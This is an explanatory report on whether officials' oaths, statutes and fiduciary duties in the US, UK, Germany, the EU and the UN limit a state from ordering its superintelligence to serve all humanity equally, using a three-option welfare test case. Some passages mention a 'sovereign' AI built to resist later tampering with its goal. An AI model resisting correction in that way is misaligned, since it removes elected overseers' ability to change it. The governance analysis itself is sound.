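# Legal and fiduciary duties of state officials as limits on an AI that serves all of humanity

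## What would it mean for a state's AI to weigh all humans equally?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many people who write about it hold that it should serve all of humanity. In this report, a "humanity-wide mandate" is a binding instruction for the system to serve all living humans, not only the citizens of the state that paid for it.

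A mandate to weigh all humans equally raises a legal problem when a government builds the system. Ministers and civil servants hold office under a constitution, act under statutes and spend money that their own citizens paid in tax. Unlike a private philanthropist, they may need permission to treat a stranger abroad exactly like a neighbour, and they may not have it. The extent of the problem depends largely on the instructions they give the system.

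The word "superintelligence" also needs a caution. In September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace the official US term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". A label for artificial intelligence in general has to cover chatbots already on sale, which are far less capable than the superintelligence that philosophers write about would be.

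### Genies and sovereigns

In his influential 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes genies from sovereigns. A genie carries out one command at a time and then waits, while a sovereign pursues broad goals on its own authority, possibly for a very long time. Governments use "sovereign AI" in a different sense, to mean AI that their own nation owns. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, places genies and sovereigns on two scales: how far the system acts on a set of preferences, and how much say humans continue to have. By this definition, an AI that does an office job unsupervised is already a modest sovereign.

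Genies and sovereigns differ greatly in law, even though the line between them is thin. A genie that understood what its user meant could often predict the next command, and someone could build a sovereign whose only goal is to do what its makers would have ordered. But officials who run a genie make a new decision with each command, and a court or a new government can step in between commands, whereas officials who switch on a sovereign decide only once. Bostrom sees an advantage in sovereigns because their builders could give no person or group special influence over the outcome and could make the system resist later tampering. But a parliament elected afterwards might then be unable to change the goal, so it matters a great deal whether the first instruction was lawful.

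### Two versions of the aim

Bostrom's common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve ethical ideals that many people share. He defends it partly on grounds of fairness, arguing that everyone should share in the gains because a project to build superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. He also thinks the principle is prudent, because rivals have less reason to race or fight if each stands to gain no matter who wins. He admits that the wording is vague, and offers it as a moral commitment that states could later make more precise and write into law and treaty.

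Similar language appears in Principle 23 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list that came out of a conference on beneficial AI. It calls for superintelligence "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". A California Legislature resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), recites the same sentence, but a resolution of that kind expresses an opinion and does not change the law.

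None of these texts settles how much each person should count. On a natural reading, all of humanity would still have benefited if Americans gained a great deal and everyone else gained a little.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), is more exact. It defines a person's extrapolated volition as what that person would want if they knew more, had more time to think and were more the person they wish to be. If Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated volition is for box B. Yudkowsky would have the AI work this out for all of humankind, including the ways people would change one another as they learned and argued, and act where the results agree. The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent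 of humanity might outweigh a faint, confused one among 60 percent. It would also need less agreement to block something than to bring it about.

Yudkowsky says the programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, partly because he wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the machine's starting goals. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives every living person equal weight. It leaves out the dead, largely because "people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in present-day politics. It also advises against using the scheme as the goal for anyone's first advanced AI, because the design is so hard to get right.

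A reader commenting on the Arbital page identifies the weak point in the case for equal weights. If the purpose is to keep the peace, equal weights seem an odd choice, since they sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The reader asks why each person shouldn't instead get enough influence to have no reason to defect. Taxpayers who fund a state's AI are investors in this sense.

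The Arbital account offers contributors a safeguard. After the AI has worked out what all of humanity would want, it works out what the contributors alone would want, weighted by their contributions, and lets them accept or reject the general result but not amend it. The check is meant to stop outcomes that the contributors would find too horrible to allow, not to repay them. One such outcome would be a majority's wish to own artificial minds as slaves.

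### Companies build it, governments move closer

For now, companies build the most capable systems. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, noted that no national government was publicly known to run a frontier project of its own. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across the board.)

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) collects the usual reasons a government might want such a project, without taking a view on whether it should happen. Very capable AI could escape human control, upset the balance of power between states, or help people make biological weapons. Without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their models, according to the think tank RAND. In 2024, a US commission on economic and security relations with China urged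 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

A host government already has strong powers short of taking over. According to Bostrom, it can block a development or a sale, insist on precautions against espionage and buy shares. Share purchases came under active discussion in Washington in 2026. In June, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Trump, like the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, was open to partial public ownership of AI companies. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a plan for leading AI companies to give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity. By October, Trump was telling *TIME* that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic ("Maybe I could do that"), according to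 *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). A federal "Super Intelligence Force" also met for the first time that month. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) describes its task as regulating AI without losing the American lead.

This is talk and early organisation, and a 5 percent shareholder cannot choose whom an AI serves. But the legal question comes up wherever officials gain enough power over a system to set its goal, whether through ownership, a contract or a licence condition. Rival proposals would give the work to an international project, which would need its own legal authority.

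### A test case

Suppose a legislature funds a national AI programme that costs its citizens 3 units of welfare in taxes. A unit is some fixed amount of wellbeing, on the generous assumption that somebody can measure it. The finished system can take one of three courses:

- Option X gives citizens 10 units and everyone else nothing.
- Option Y gives citizens 1 unit and everyone else 60.
- Option Z gives citizens 4 units and everyone else 40.

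These are totals for each group. Which course the system takes depends on its instructions.

Equal weighting is the strictest form of the mandate to serve all of humanity. It counts a gain or loss the same whoever receives it. The system adds up everyone's gains and losses under each option and picks option Y, which has the highest total. The state's citizens contribute 3 units and receive 1, a net loss of 2.

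Equal weighting with a citizens' floor still counts everyone equally, but it excludes any option that would leave the paying state's citizens, as a group, worse off than they would have been without the programme. That excludes Y. Of the two remaining options, Z does far more good in total, and it leaves citizens better off by 1.

Under "citizens first with limits", the system pursues the good of its own citizens but may not harm other people in certain ways. Option X harms nobody, so the system picks it and citizens end up 7 units ahead. If X had produced its 10 units by poisoning a neighbouring country's rivers, the limits could have ruled it out.

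| Option | Citizens, after tax | Everyone else | Total, after tax | Instruction that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +7 | 0 | 7 | Citizens first with limits |
| Y | −2 | +60 | 58 | Equal weighting |
| Z | +1 | +40 | 41 | Equal weighting with a citizens' floor |

The tax is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the choice under equal weighting, but it does affect whether an option meets the floor. Officials who treated the 3 units of tax as already spent would count Y as a gain of 1 for citizens and approve it.

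The floor limits what may happen to citizens, which is different from counting foreigners for less. Let one unit for a foreigner count as *w* units for a citizen. Before tax, X scores 10, Y scores 1 + 60*w* and Z scores 4 + 40*w*. All three score 10 at *w* = 0.15. Above that Y wins, and below it X wins, so no fixed discount makes Z the sole winner. With other numbers, Z could score highest for some values of *w*, but a drafter would still have to write the floor and the discount as different clauses.

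Some of the proposals described earlier fit the test case better than others. The common good principle seems to exclude X, which does nothing for most of humanity, and to allow either Y or Z. Yudkowsky's scheme has no exact match because it counts wishes and the test case counts welfare, but its equal votes put it closest to equal weighting. Even its check for contributors is weaker than the citizens' floor, since a loss of 2 units is hardly a horror and Y would probably pass.

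The conflict is sharper because a state's citizens are a small share of humanity. Americans are about 4.2 percent, by Bostrom's figures, which leaves roughly 23 people elsewhere for each American. Under equal weighting, a benefit of one unit to every American therefore counts for less than a twentieth of a unit to everybody else. Citizens of Germany or the United Kingdom are an even smaller share. If the United States is the paying state, even Z gives the average American less than the average foreigner after tax, though more than twice as much before tax. And because the floor protects citizens only as a group, some individual taxpayers could still lose.

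Putting citizens first can produce great inequality among all humans. Bostrom calculates that a nationalised US project in which Americans held equal stakes and foreigners held none would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. That is higher than his rough estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership, which is already very unequal.

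### What makes an instruction lawful

Legal norms are ranked, and a lower norm must comply with those above it. In the United States and Germany, a written constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes, and courts can set aside a statute that conflicts with the constitution. The United Kingdom has no single constitutional document, and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. A statute might create the AI programme, name the agency in charge and state the programme's purpose.

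An appropriation is a legislature's permission to spend a sum of public money for a stated purpose. It is usually a statute too, but its role is narrower because it governs spending. An agency can have the power to do something but no money for it, or only money set aside for something else. An executive order, a US president's written direction to the executive branch, ranks below all of these. It needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and the next president can withdraw it. An official's instruction setting the AI system's goal ranks lower still.

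A legislature can also fund a project that most of its members never knowingly approved. Bostrom points out that Congress paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, but only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the project existed. Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Officials who exceed their legal powers act ultra vires ("beyond the powers"), and the act is unlawful however good its aim. In 1952, for example, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held that neither the Constitution nor any Act of Congress gave him that power.

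The purpose of a legal power also limits how officials may use it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might centralise AGI development under the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive make companies accept contracts that promote national defence. How far the Act would reach in practice is contested. If an official used it to obtain the system and then ordered option Y, the official would have to explain how 60 units of welfare abroad serve the defence of the United States. The official might argue that making neighbours richer would lead to fewer wars.

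Even a clear duty does not guarantee that anybody can take the official to court. A court hears a complaint only from someone with standing, the personal stake it requires. US federal courts require a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. English courts require a "sufficient interest", which is generally easier to show. German administrative courts usually require claimants to argue that the state has violated a right of their own.

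If a US statute contained the citizens' floor and an official chose Y anyway, the official would have broken the law, but possibly nobody could sue. Each citizen would have lost a small part of those 2 units, much like every other taxpayer, and US federal courts usually refuse to hear grievances that the whole public shares. The duty would still have some force, because government lawyers could refuse to approve the instruction, auditors could report it, and the legislature could cut off the money. Most of these remedies are slow. They might take effect before a genie's next command, but they could easily come too late for a sovereign built to resist changes to its goal.

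## What do officials swear to do, and for whom?

Most senior officials make a public promise when they take office. Of American, British and German ministers, only the Germans promise to promote their people's welfare. If the law required officials to put their own citizens first, one might expect these promises to include that duty.

### A constitution, a monarch and a people

The US Constitution sets the exact wording of the president's oath. The president swears to "faithfully execute the Office of President" and to "preserve, protect and defend the Constitution". In the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Oath of Office Clause*, the federal appeals judge Gregory Katsas and Seanhenry VanDyke (2025) write that a draft from August 1787 had only the first promise. James Madison and George Mason proposed the second, and the convention adopted it by seven states to one, although James Wilson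 thought it unnecessary because the general oath for officeholders already covered the president. Neither promise mentions citizens or anybody's welfare, though some scholars read "faithfully" as evidence of a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to use power over other people's affairs loyally and carefully for them.

Other US officials swear to support the Constitution, as Article VI requires. In the current wording, from the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), they promise to defend the Constitution against "all enemies, foreign and domestic", to bear it "true faith and allegiance", and to carry out their duties well and faithfully. The oath refers to both foreigners and Americans only as possible enemies of the Constitution.

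In the Heritage Foundation's *The Oath or Affirmation Clause*, Katsas and Andrew Smith (2025) conclude that an officer's loyalties "lie foremost with the Constitution". They cite Justice Joseph Story, who upheld the Fugitive Slave Act in 1842 despite his abolitionist convictions, explaining that he could not set aside his solemn obligations as he pleased. Similarly, the oath does not allow officials to replace the law with a private belief, whether they believe that every human counts equally or that Americans count for more.

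British ministers swear their oaths to a person, the monarch. Under the *Promissory Oaths Act 1868*, holders of the most senior posts promise to bear true allegiance to the monarch "according to law" and to "well and truly serve" him or her in their office. The *Ministers of the Crown Act 1975* extends both oaths to certain other ministers. Since the monarch acts on ministers' advice, a promise to serve the monarch leaves ministers free to pursue almost any lawful policy.

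Cabinet ministers also join the Privy Council, a formal body of advisers to the monarch. Its oath, which the parliamentary record Hansard (1998) gives in full, includes a promise to defend the Crown's powers against "all Foreign Princes, Persons, Prelates, States, or Potentates". The promise could matter if Britain wanted to let foreign governments control its AI system, but it does not affect whether Britain may use its own powers to benefit foreigners.

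The German oath is far more specific about whom officials serve. Under Article 56 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, presidents swear to devote themselves to the good of the German people, promote its welfare and protect it from harm (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, *Grundgesetz für die Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, 2025). They also swear to uphold and defend the Basic Law and federal laws, fulfil their duties conscientiously, and do justice to everyone ("gegen jedermann"). Article 64 requires the same oath of the chancellor and federal ministers.

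### Officials who answer to no government

International officials promise to act independently of every national government, including their own. Article 100 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations (2018) reprints with its staff rules, forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. It also commits member states not to try to influence them. The United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) cover experts on UN missions and officials outside the Secretariat, who commit in a written declaration to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view".

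Members of the European Commission, the EU's executive, give a similar undertaking before the Court of Justice of the European Union. They promise to be completely independent, to act in the general interest of the Union, and to take no instructions from any government. A British politician could once have sworn the Privy Council's oath and later made this promise. In 1996 Lord Pearson of Rannoch asked the government whether the commissioners' undertaking took precedence over the Privy Council's oath (Hansard, 1996).

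Neither group promises to serve humanity. The UN is an organisation of states, and the EU's general interest covers a limited group of countries.

### What an oath does in law

In January 2009 Chief Justice John Roberts misplaced the word "faithfully" while swearing in Barack Obama, who repeated the oath the next day to be safe. *Amtseid à la Obama* (Haensle, 2009) starts from that mistake and analyzes the German oath.

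German lawyers classify the oath as promissory, meaning that it is a promise about future conduct rather than a statement of fact. Officials do not need to swear it to take office. A president takes office by accepting election, once the predecessor's term has ended, and a chancellor or minister by receiving a certificate of appointment. An official who refused to swear would violate the constitution, but their acts would still be valid on what Haensle takes to be the prevailing view. Britain is stricter, since the 1868 Act removes a minister who declines the oath.

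The oath also confirms powers and duties already in the Basic Law and statutes rather than creating new ones. As evidence, Haensle points out that the president and the chancellor swear identical words although their powers are completely different. A chancellor therefore could not cite "the good of the German people" as authority to build an AI system and set its goal, and would need another provision. The same applies to a critic who wants to show that equal weighting is legally banned.

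Breaking the oath is not perjury. Haensle's reasons are that it is hard to derive concrete instructions from the text and that linking constitutional duties to criminal punishment would go against German legal tradition. The oath's purpose is largely moral. It is meant to strengthen an official's conscience and fear of social disapproval. It also lets officials whom the people did not directly elect commit themselves to the people's good in front of parliament.

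In Germany, one oath did have large legal consequences. Under the Nazis, civil servants swore loyalty to Hitler personally. In 1953 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this oath had given their employment a new basis, which depended on the regime. The court concluded that all civil service appointments had therefore ended with the regime on 8 May 1945. Today's officials make their promise to the people, and the oath's text commits them to the constitution and the laws.

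American law is less settled. Katsas and VanDyke's Heritage Foundation essay leaves open whether the president's oath binds only the conscience or has definite legal content, and if it does, whether that content expands or limits the president's powers. Abraham Lincoln took the broader view of presidential power, arguing that his oath obliged him to preserve the nation by every indispensable means and that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if preserving the Constitution required them.

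Justice Lucius Lamar took the narrower view in his dissent in an 1890 case about a US marshal who killed a man to protect a Supreme Court justice. No statute authorised marshals to act as bodyguards, but the Court sided with the marshal. Lamar argued that a president also swears to preserve Congress's powers, and that only Congress could provide bodyguards.

A president might use Lincoln's argument if a pledge to serve all of humanity were the only way to prevent a war over superintelligence. This scenario is an extreme version of Bostrom's point that shared benefits reduce the motive to fight. But the argument would justify only as much generosity as peace required, and in Lamar's view the president would still need a statute.

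Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution disqualifies certain people from office if they swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Giving an AI system an overly generous goal is not insurrection, so this rule would not cover it.

### Who can punish a broken oath?

Article 61 of Germany's Basic Law lets two-thirds of either the Bundestag (the elected parliament) or the Bundesrat (which represents the states) impeach the president for intentionally violating the Basic Law or a federal statute. The Federal Constitutional Court can then remove the president. But the president's role is mostly ceremonial, and the procedure doesn't apply to the chancellor or ministers, who are more likely to be the ones instructing an AI system.

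According to Haensle, if a chancellor refuses to swear the oath, the Bundestag could go to the Constitutional Court, but the court could only declare that the duty exists. The effective remedy is a vote of no confidence under Article 67, in which the Bundestag must elect a successor by a majority of its members, at least 48 hours after the motion. The Bundestag cannot vote out a single minister, so it has to threaten the chancellor with such a vote, and the chancellor would then probably dismiss the minister.

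A chancellor who swore the oath and then ignored it would face the same vote, because members of the Bundestag need no legal ground to withdraw their confidence. They could remove a chancellor for lawfully choosing option Y, or keep one who had clearly broken the law.

In the United States, Congress can impeach the president, cabinet members and other civil officers. The House of Representatives brings charges by a simple majority, and the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to convict. The Constitution's grounds are treason, bribery and "other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". A broken oath is not on the list, but the House accused Bill Clinton in 1998 and Donald Trump in 2019 of violating their oaths. The Senate acquitted both.

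EU commissioners face a more direct legal sanction. The Court of Justice can order a commissioner who breaches the undertaking to resign or forfeit pension rights, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. In 2006 the Court found that a former commissioner, Édith Cresson, had breached her obligations by favouring an acquaintance for a post as her adviser, but it let her keep her pension.

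### Does the German oath rule out equal weighting?

Suppose a German minister orders option Y from the test case, which leaves citizens 2 units worse off after tax. The minister swore to increase the German people's benefit and protect them from harm, and has knowingly done the opposite. This objection is stronger because the oath promises justice towards everyone but benefit only to the German people. If both promises had the same scope, there would be little reason to word them differently.

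The German promise of "justice towards everyone" probably doesn't help the minister, because similar phrases elsewhere suggest that it has a modest meaning. British judges promise under the 1868 Act to "do right to all manner of people" according to the laws of the realm, and Pennsylvania's constitution of 1776 had officeholders promise equal justice to all men "according to law". Such promises require officials to apply the law impartially. A judge can treat a foreign litigant fairly without wanting the state to spend as much on that person as on a citizen. Read this way, the German promise restricts what officials may do to outsiders, much like the limits in "citizens first with limits".

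A better reply for the minister is that serving a people can include serving the world it lives in. Wars and epidemics abroad reach Germany, and German exporters need customers. That would be enough in many real decisions. In the test case, however, the 1 unit that Y gives citizens already includes everything they gain from benefits to other countries. A minister who expects richer neighbours to bring Germans another 5 units is disputing the figures. With those 5 units added, Y would leave citizens 3 units ahead and satisfy the citizens' floor.

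The reply can also work without any benefit returning to Germans. In the preamble to the Basic Law, the German people declare their will to serve world peace as an equal partner in a united Europe, and in Article 1 they acknowledge human rights as the basis of peace and justice in the world. If the people have adopted these aims as their own, an official who advances them is serving the people, even when no German becomes richer or safer. This is a good answer to anyone who equates the good of the German people with German welfare. But peace and human rights are particular goals, and a state can work hard for both without counting every small gain to a foreigner as equal to the same gain to a citizen. The reply therefore reconciles the oath with generosity towards foreigners, but not with giving their interests equal weight.

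Ministers also swear to uphold federal laws, so if the Bundestag validly passed a statute requiring equal weighting, a minister who refused to choose Y would break that part of the oath. The words about the German people therefore matter most when no statute specifies whom the system should serve. Even then, according to Haensle, they mainly help to show what the office is for.

### Matching the oaths to the three instructions

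| Who promises | Whom or what they promise to serve | Instruction that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| US president and other US officials | The Constitution and the duties of the office | None in particular |
| British ministers | The monarch, according to law | None in particular |
| German president, chancellor and ministers | The German people, with justice towards everyone | Citizens first with limits |
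| EU commissioners | The general interest of the Union | Citizens first with limits, applied to the whole Union |
| UN staff | The interests of the United Nations | Equal weighting, loosely |

American and British officials could carry out any of the three instructions without breaking their oaths, provided that they had legal authority for it.

German officials could also defend equal weighting with a citizens' floor. They promise to increase the people's benefit, not to maximize it, and option Z leaves citizens 1 unit ahead. The oath refers to the people as a whole, just as the floor protects citizens as a group. A strict reader might still object that a minister who passes up the 7 units offered by option X is not devoting all their strength to the German people.

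UN staff come closest to equal weighting because they may not favour any country's citizens. But the UN's interests differ from the sum of human welfare because its member states set its programmes, and in the General Assembly Tuvalu has the same vote as India. If a state paid for an AI system and handed it to UN staff to run, the UN declaration would also bar them from taking an order from that state's government to respect a floor for its taxpayers. The UN itself would have to adopt the floor.

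## Do officials owe their citizens a fiduciary duty that courts enforce?

If oaths mostly confirm duties found elsewhere in the law, a critic of equal weighting needs another legal basis for the objection. One candidate is the fiduciary duty that private law imposes on trustees, lawyers and company directors. If officials owed their citizens such a duty, equal weighting would usually breach it, whatever their oaths said.

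### What a trustee owes

Suppose a grandmother leaves £100,000 to a trustee for her grandchildren, Amina and Ben. The trustee legally owns the money and decides how to invest and spend it. But the trustee may use these powers only for the grandchildren, who are called the beneficiaries.

The duty of loyalty forbids the trustee to profit personally from the trust or to favour outsiders over the grandchildren. The duty of care requires the trustee to manage the money as prudently as a sensible person would manage somebody else's. The trustee must also be fair between Amina and Ben, for example by not choosing investments that pay Amina a high income now and leave little for Ben later. Lawyers disagree about which of these duties are distinctively fiduciary. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (Bray and Miller 2020) reports that some scholars count only loyalty, and that American law adds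 care.

The duty of fairness applies only among the beneficiaries. Suppose £1,000 would pay either for Ben's music lessons or for an operation to save a stranger's sight. A trustee who counted everyone equally would pay for the operation. That would be an admirable use of the trustee's own money, but with the trust's money it is a breach, and a court could order the trustee to repay it even though the trustee gained nothing.

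The gift would be lawful if the terms of the trust allowed gifts to strangers. The grandchildren could also agree to it, but their consent protects the trustee only if they are adults, understand what they are giving up and choose freely. Amina can consent only for her own share, not for Ben's.

In the test case, a trustee for the citizens would have to choose option X, which leaves them 7 units ahead after tax. Option Y is plainly a breach because it leaves them 2 units worse off. Option Z would also be a breach, because it gives up 6 of those 7 units to benefit other people. So a trustee's full duty would rule out equal weighting, even with a citizens' floor. "Citizens first with limits" fits that duty much better, since a trustee may not, for example, poison a neighbour's river to raise the trust's income.

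### Who could consent for a whole people?

A state cannot collect a signature from every citizen. The nearest equivalents are a statute passed by elected representatives and a referendum.

The US Constitution bars federal officers from accepting gifts or titles from foreign states "without the Consent of the Congress", so Congress can permit something that might otherwise divide an officer's loyalty. *Fiduciary Constitutionalism* (Leib and Shugerman, 2019) lists this clause among the Constitution's references to offices of trust.

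Still, a legislature's vote differs from the consent of beneficiaries because the majority binds the minority, along with children and people not yet born, whereas Amina's consent could never bind Ben. A statute is therefore more like a new clause in the trust deed. And if legislators are fiduciaries themselves, as several American scholars believe, it is unclear why they could excuse disloyalty to the people they serve, since one trustee cannot forgive another's breach on the beneficiaries' behalf unless the deed allows it.

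In a referendum, citizens at least give their own answer, although the majority still decides. The United States has no national referendum, and in the United Kingdom the result binds the government only if a statute makes it binding.

In either case, people would need to know what they were agreeing to. Citizens would not learn from a bill to develop AI "for the benefit of all" that they might end up 2 units worse off. Congress funded the Manhattan Project unwittingly, so its funding was not informed consent either.

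### The argument from "faithful execution"

Some American scholars hold that public officials are already fiduciaries in law. One version of the argument starts from the president's oath to "faithfully execute" the office and a separate clause requiring the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

Leib and Shugerman, drawing on research with Andrew Kent, trace this language through English and colonial documents back to Magna Carta in 1215. Georgia's charter of 1732, for instance, required officers to swear to the "faithful and due execution of their trust". Similar wording applied to mayors and sheriffs and appeared in private trusts, wills and company charters. Kent, Leib and Shugerman conclude that faithful officials had to stay within their legal powers, avoid profiting from their office and act diligently and in good faith.

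In Leib and Shugerman's view, the phrase belonged to an older law of public office, whose demands look much like those on a modern fiduciary. They do not claim that the framers copied private trust law. They nevertheless argue that the phrase makes a pardon invalid if the president grants it for self-protection, and that a prosecutor could go ahead with the case and let a court rule on the pardon. Bernick (2019), in *Faithful Execution*, likewise argues that judges must decide whether presidents have faithfully used the discretion that statutes give them.

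Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman apply the idea to the whole Constitution, which they compare to a power of attorney, a document that lets one person manage another's affairs. Law & Liberty's *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document* summarises their view that officials act on behalf of "We the People" and owe duties similar to those in private law. Robert Natelson, who did much to start this line of research, emphasises fairness between beneficiaries. In the Independence Institute's *The Constitution was adopted amid a belief that government is a public trust*, he describes how he and his co-authors used this principle to defend the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against racial segregation in Washington's schools. They argue that a fiduciary may not treat beneficiaries differently without reasonable cause, and that skin colour is not a reasonable cause in education.

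If "We the People" are the beneficiaries, a president who chose option Y without instructions from Congress would have to explain why Americans should bear the loss. But if Congress validly ordered equal weighting, a president who quietly told the system to favour Americans would violate the duty of faithful execution. That duty requires a president to "diligently and steadily execute Congress's commands", according to the article by Kent, Leib and Shugerman quoted in Fordham Law School's *Unfit for Office* (2019).

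### Why critics call it a metaphor

Bray and Miller agree that officials have a moral obligation to serve the people, but they deny that this obligation implies a legal duty modelled on private law.

Supporters of a fiduciary duty often trace the idea to Plato, whose ideal state has rulers called "guardians" in English. Bray and Miller reply that Homer uses the same Greek word for sentries, and that Plato passed over words closer to legal guardianship. Cicero did liken government to the guardianship of a minor, but he presented this as an analogy. John Locke wrote that legislators hold a "fiduciary" power, but like Plato and Cicero, he did not propose that citizens could sue over its abuse. He left it to the people to judge whether legislators had abused their power, through removal or rebellion.

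Bray and Miller's historical objection is that no general "fiduciary law" existed when the framers wrote the Constitution. Lawyers knew separate rules for trustees, agents and similar roles. Someone whose agent cheated them could sue before a jury and perhaps win punitive damages. A trust's beneficiaries went to a court of equity, which had no jury and could make the trustee hand over any profit. Anyone who calls the president a fiduciary should therefore be able to say which kind. Bray and Miller also distrust how convenient the theory has been. Some scholars used it against President Obama's health-care law, and others used it against self-dealing under President Trump.

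Davis (2014), in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government*, argues that public officials have no defined class of beneficiaries and no single goal to maximise. A trustee knows who Amina and Ben are. An official might serve voters, taxpayers, residents or future generations, and these groups want different things. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use fiduciary duty against equal weighting. Whether foreigners count is the very point in dispute, and the duty of loyalty cannot settle it until somebody has named the beneficiary. (Some theorists name humanity.)

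Some fiduciaries serve a purpose rather than particular people, under what *Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold 2015) calls a "governance mandate". The trustees of a cancer research charity, for example, must be loyal to its purpose. If a statute gave an AI agency the purpose of improving human welfare everywhere, the agency's officials could show their loyalty by giving foreigners' welfare the same weight as citizens'.

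Some court decisions support an enforceable fiduciary duty. Leib and Shugerman cite a New Jersey ruling from 1952 that a citizen "is not at the mercy of his servants" and may sue in a civil court. In 1910 the US Supreme Court held that a public official must give up any profit from a conflict of interest, and in 1980 it enforced a former CIA agent's duty of confidentiality. But the Supreme Court cases concerned one man who had enriched himself and another who had broken a confidence, and an official who orders option Y does neither.

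Leib and Shugerman also acknowledge that there is "precious little" to show whether courts or political bodies should enforce the general duties of public office. In *Fiduciary Principles and Public Offices*, Leib and Galoob (2019) agree that such duties are hard to enforce directly in the public sector.

A duty can exist without a clear remedy. The Constitution requires the president to report to Congress on the state of the Union, even if no citizen could sue over a missing report. Bray and Miller therefore go a little too far when they treat uncertainty about the remedy as a reason to doubt that the fiduciary duty exists. But the lack of a clear remedy matters a great deal to whether a court would stop an official from choosing Y.

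Courts have been cautious even where the government manages property for identifiable people. The United States holds land and money in trust for Native American tribes. When the Jicarilla Apache Nation alleged mismanagement, it asked to see the government's legal advice, which a private trustee might have had to disclose. Davis recounts that the Supreme Court refused the request in 2011, reasoning that the government represents many competing public interests.

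English judges drew a similar line in 1882, in *Kinloch v Secretary of State for India*. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Selborne, distinguished ordinary trusts, which courts administer, from trusts "in the higher sense", such as those the Crown may place in public officers. The ordinary courts of equity had no power to enforce trusts of this second kind.

### Honest services and personal gain

American prosecutors once came close to enforcing a broad duty of loyalty through criminal law. Federal fraud statutes cover schemes to deprive people of the "intangible right of honest services", and federal courts have said elected officials generally owe the electorate a fiduciary duty. In the 1970s, according to Davis, the Justice Department began prosecuting officials for disloyalty even when nobody had lost money or property.

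Marvin Mandel, the governor of Maryland, promoted legislation that benefited his friends in the racetrack business. A federal appeals court held that he could be guilty of fraud although prosecutors had not shown that his friends offered a bribe or that he had a direct interest in the business. Critics objected that the law had become far too vague, because political favours are an old and visible part of American politics and an official could hardly know which of them were crimes.

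In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court confined honest-services fraud to bribes and kickbacks. The defendant was a former chief executive of the energy company Enron, but the ruling applies to public officials too. An official who ordered option Y might therefore commit the offence if they did so in return for a payment from a foreign government, but not if they acted out of conviction. Davis adds that only the Justice Department can bring these prosecutions, so taxpayers who felt cheated could not start one.

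The Court's reason was specific to criminal law, which must give people fair warning of what it forbids. Davis thinks many of the same objections apply to civil claims, because a broad duty would still draw judges into ordinary political decisions.

### London's ratepayers

English courts have gone further in enforcing such a duty, but mainly against local councils. Their leading cases are also closer to the AI problem, because the councillors gained nothing and were generous with other people's money.

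In the early 1920s the council of Poplar, a poor borough in East London, paid its lowest grade of workers, men and women alike, at least £4 a week. It kept that minimum even though the cost of living fell within a year from 176 to 82 percent above its level before the First World War. The council said a public authority should be a model employer. A government auditor regarded the excess as a gift and ordered named councillors to repay £5,000 personally.

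The law allowed the council to pay such wages as it "may think fit", and nobody alleged bad faith. But in *Roberts v Hopwood* (1925), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, sided with the auditor. Councils raised money through "rates", a local property tax. Lord Atkinson held that councils stood "somewhat in the position of trustees or managers" towards ratepayers and had to show "a due and alert regard" for their interests.

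Lord Atkinson also complained of "eccentric principles of socialistic philanthropy" and of a "feminist ambition" for equal wages. Parliament has since required equal pay by law. A duty of this kind depends heavily on what judges consider eccentric, and some might well consider it eccentric for a minister to value a stranger abroad as highly as a British taxpayer.

In the 1950s, the Court of Appeal relied on the same duty in *Prescott v Birmingham Corporation* to stop Birmingham from giving pensioners free bus travel. Parliament responded in 1955 with a statute that legalised existing schemes of this sort. The councils' schemes became lawful because the legislature approved them, without every ratepayer having to agree, which is roughly how consent works in public law.

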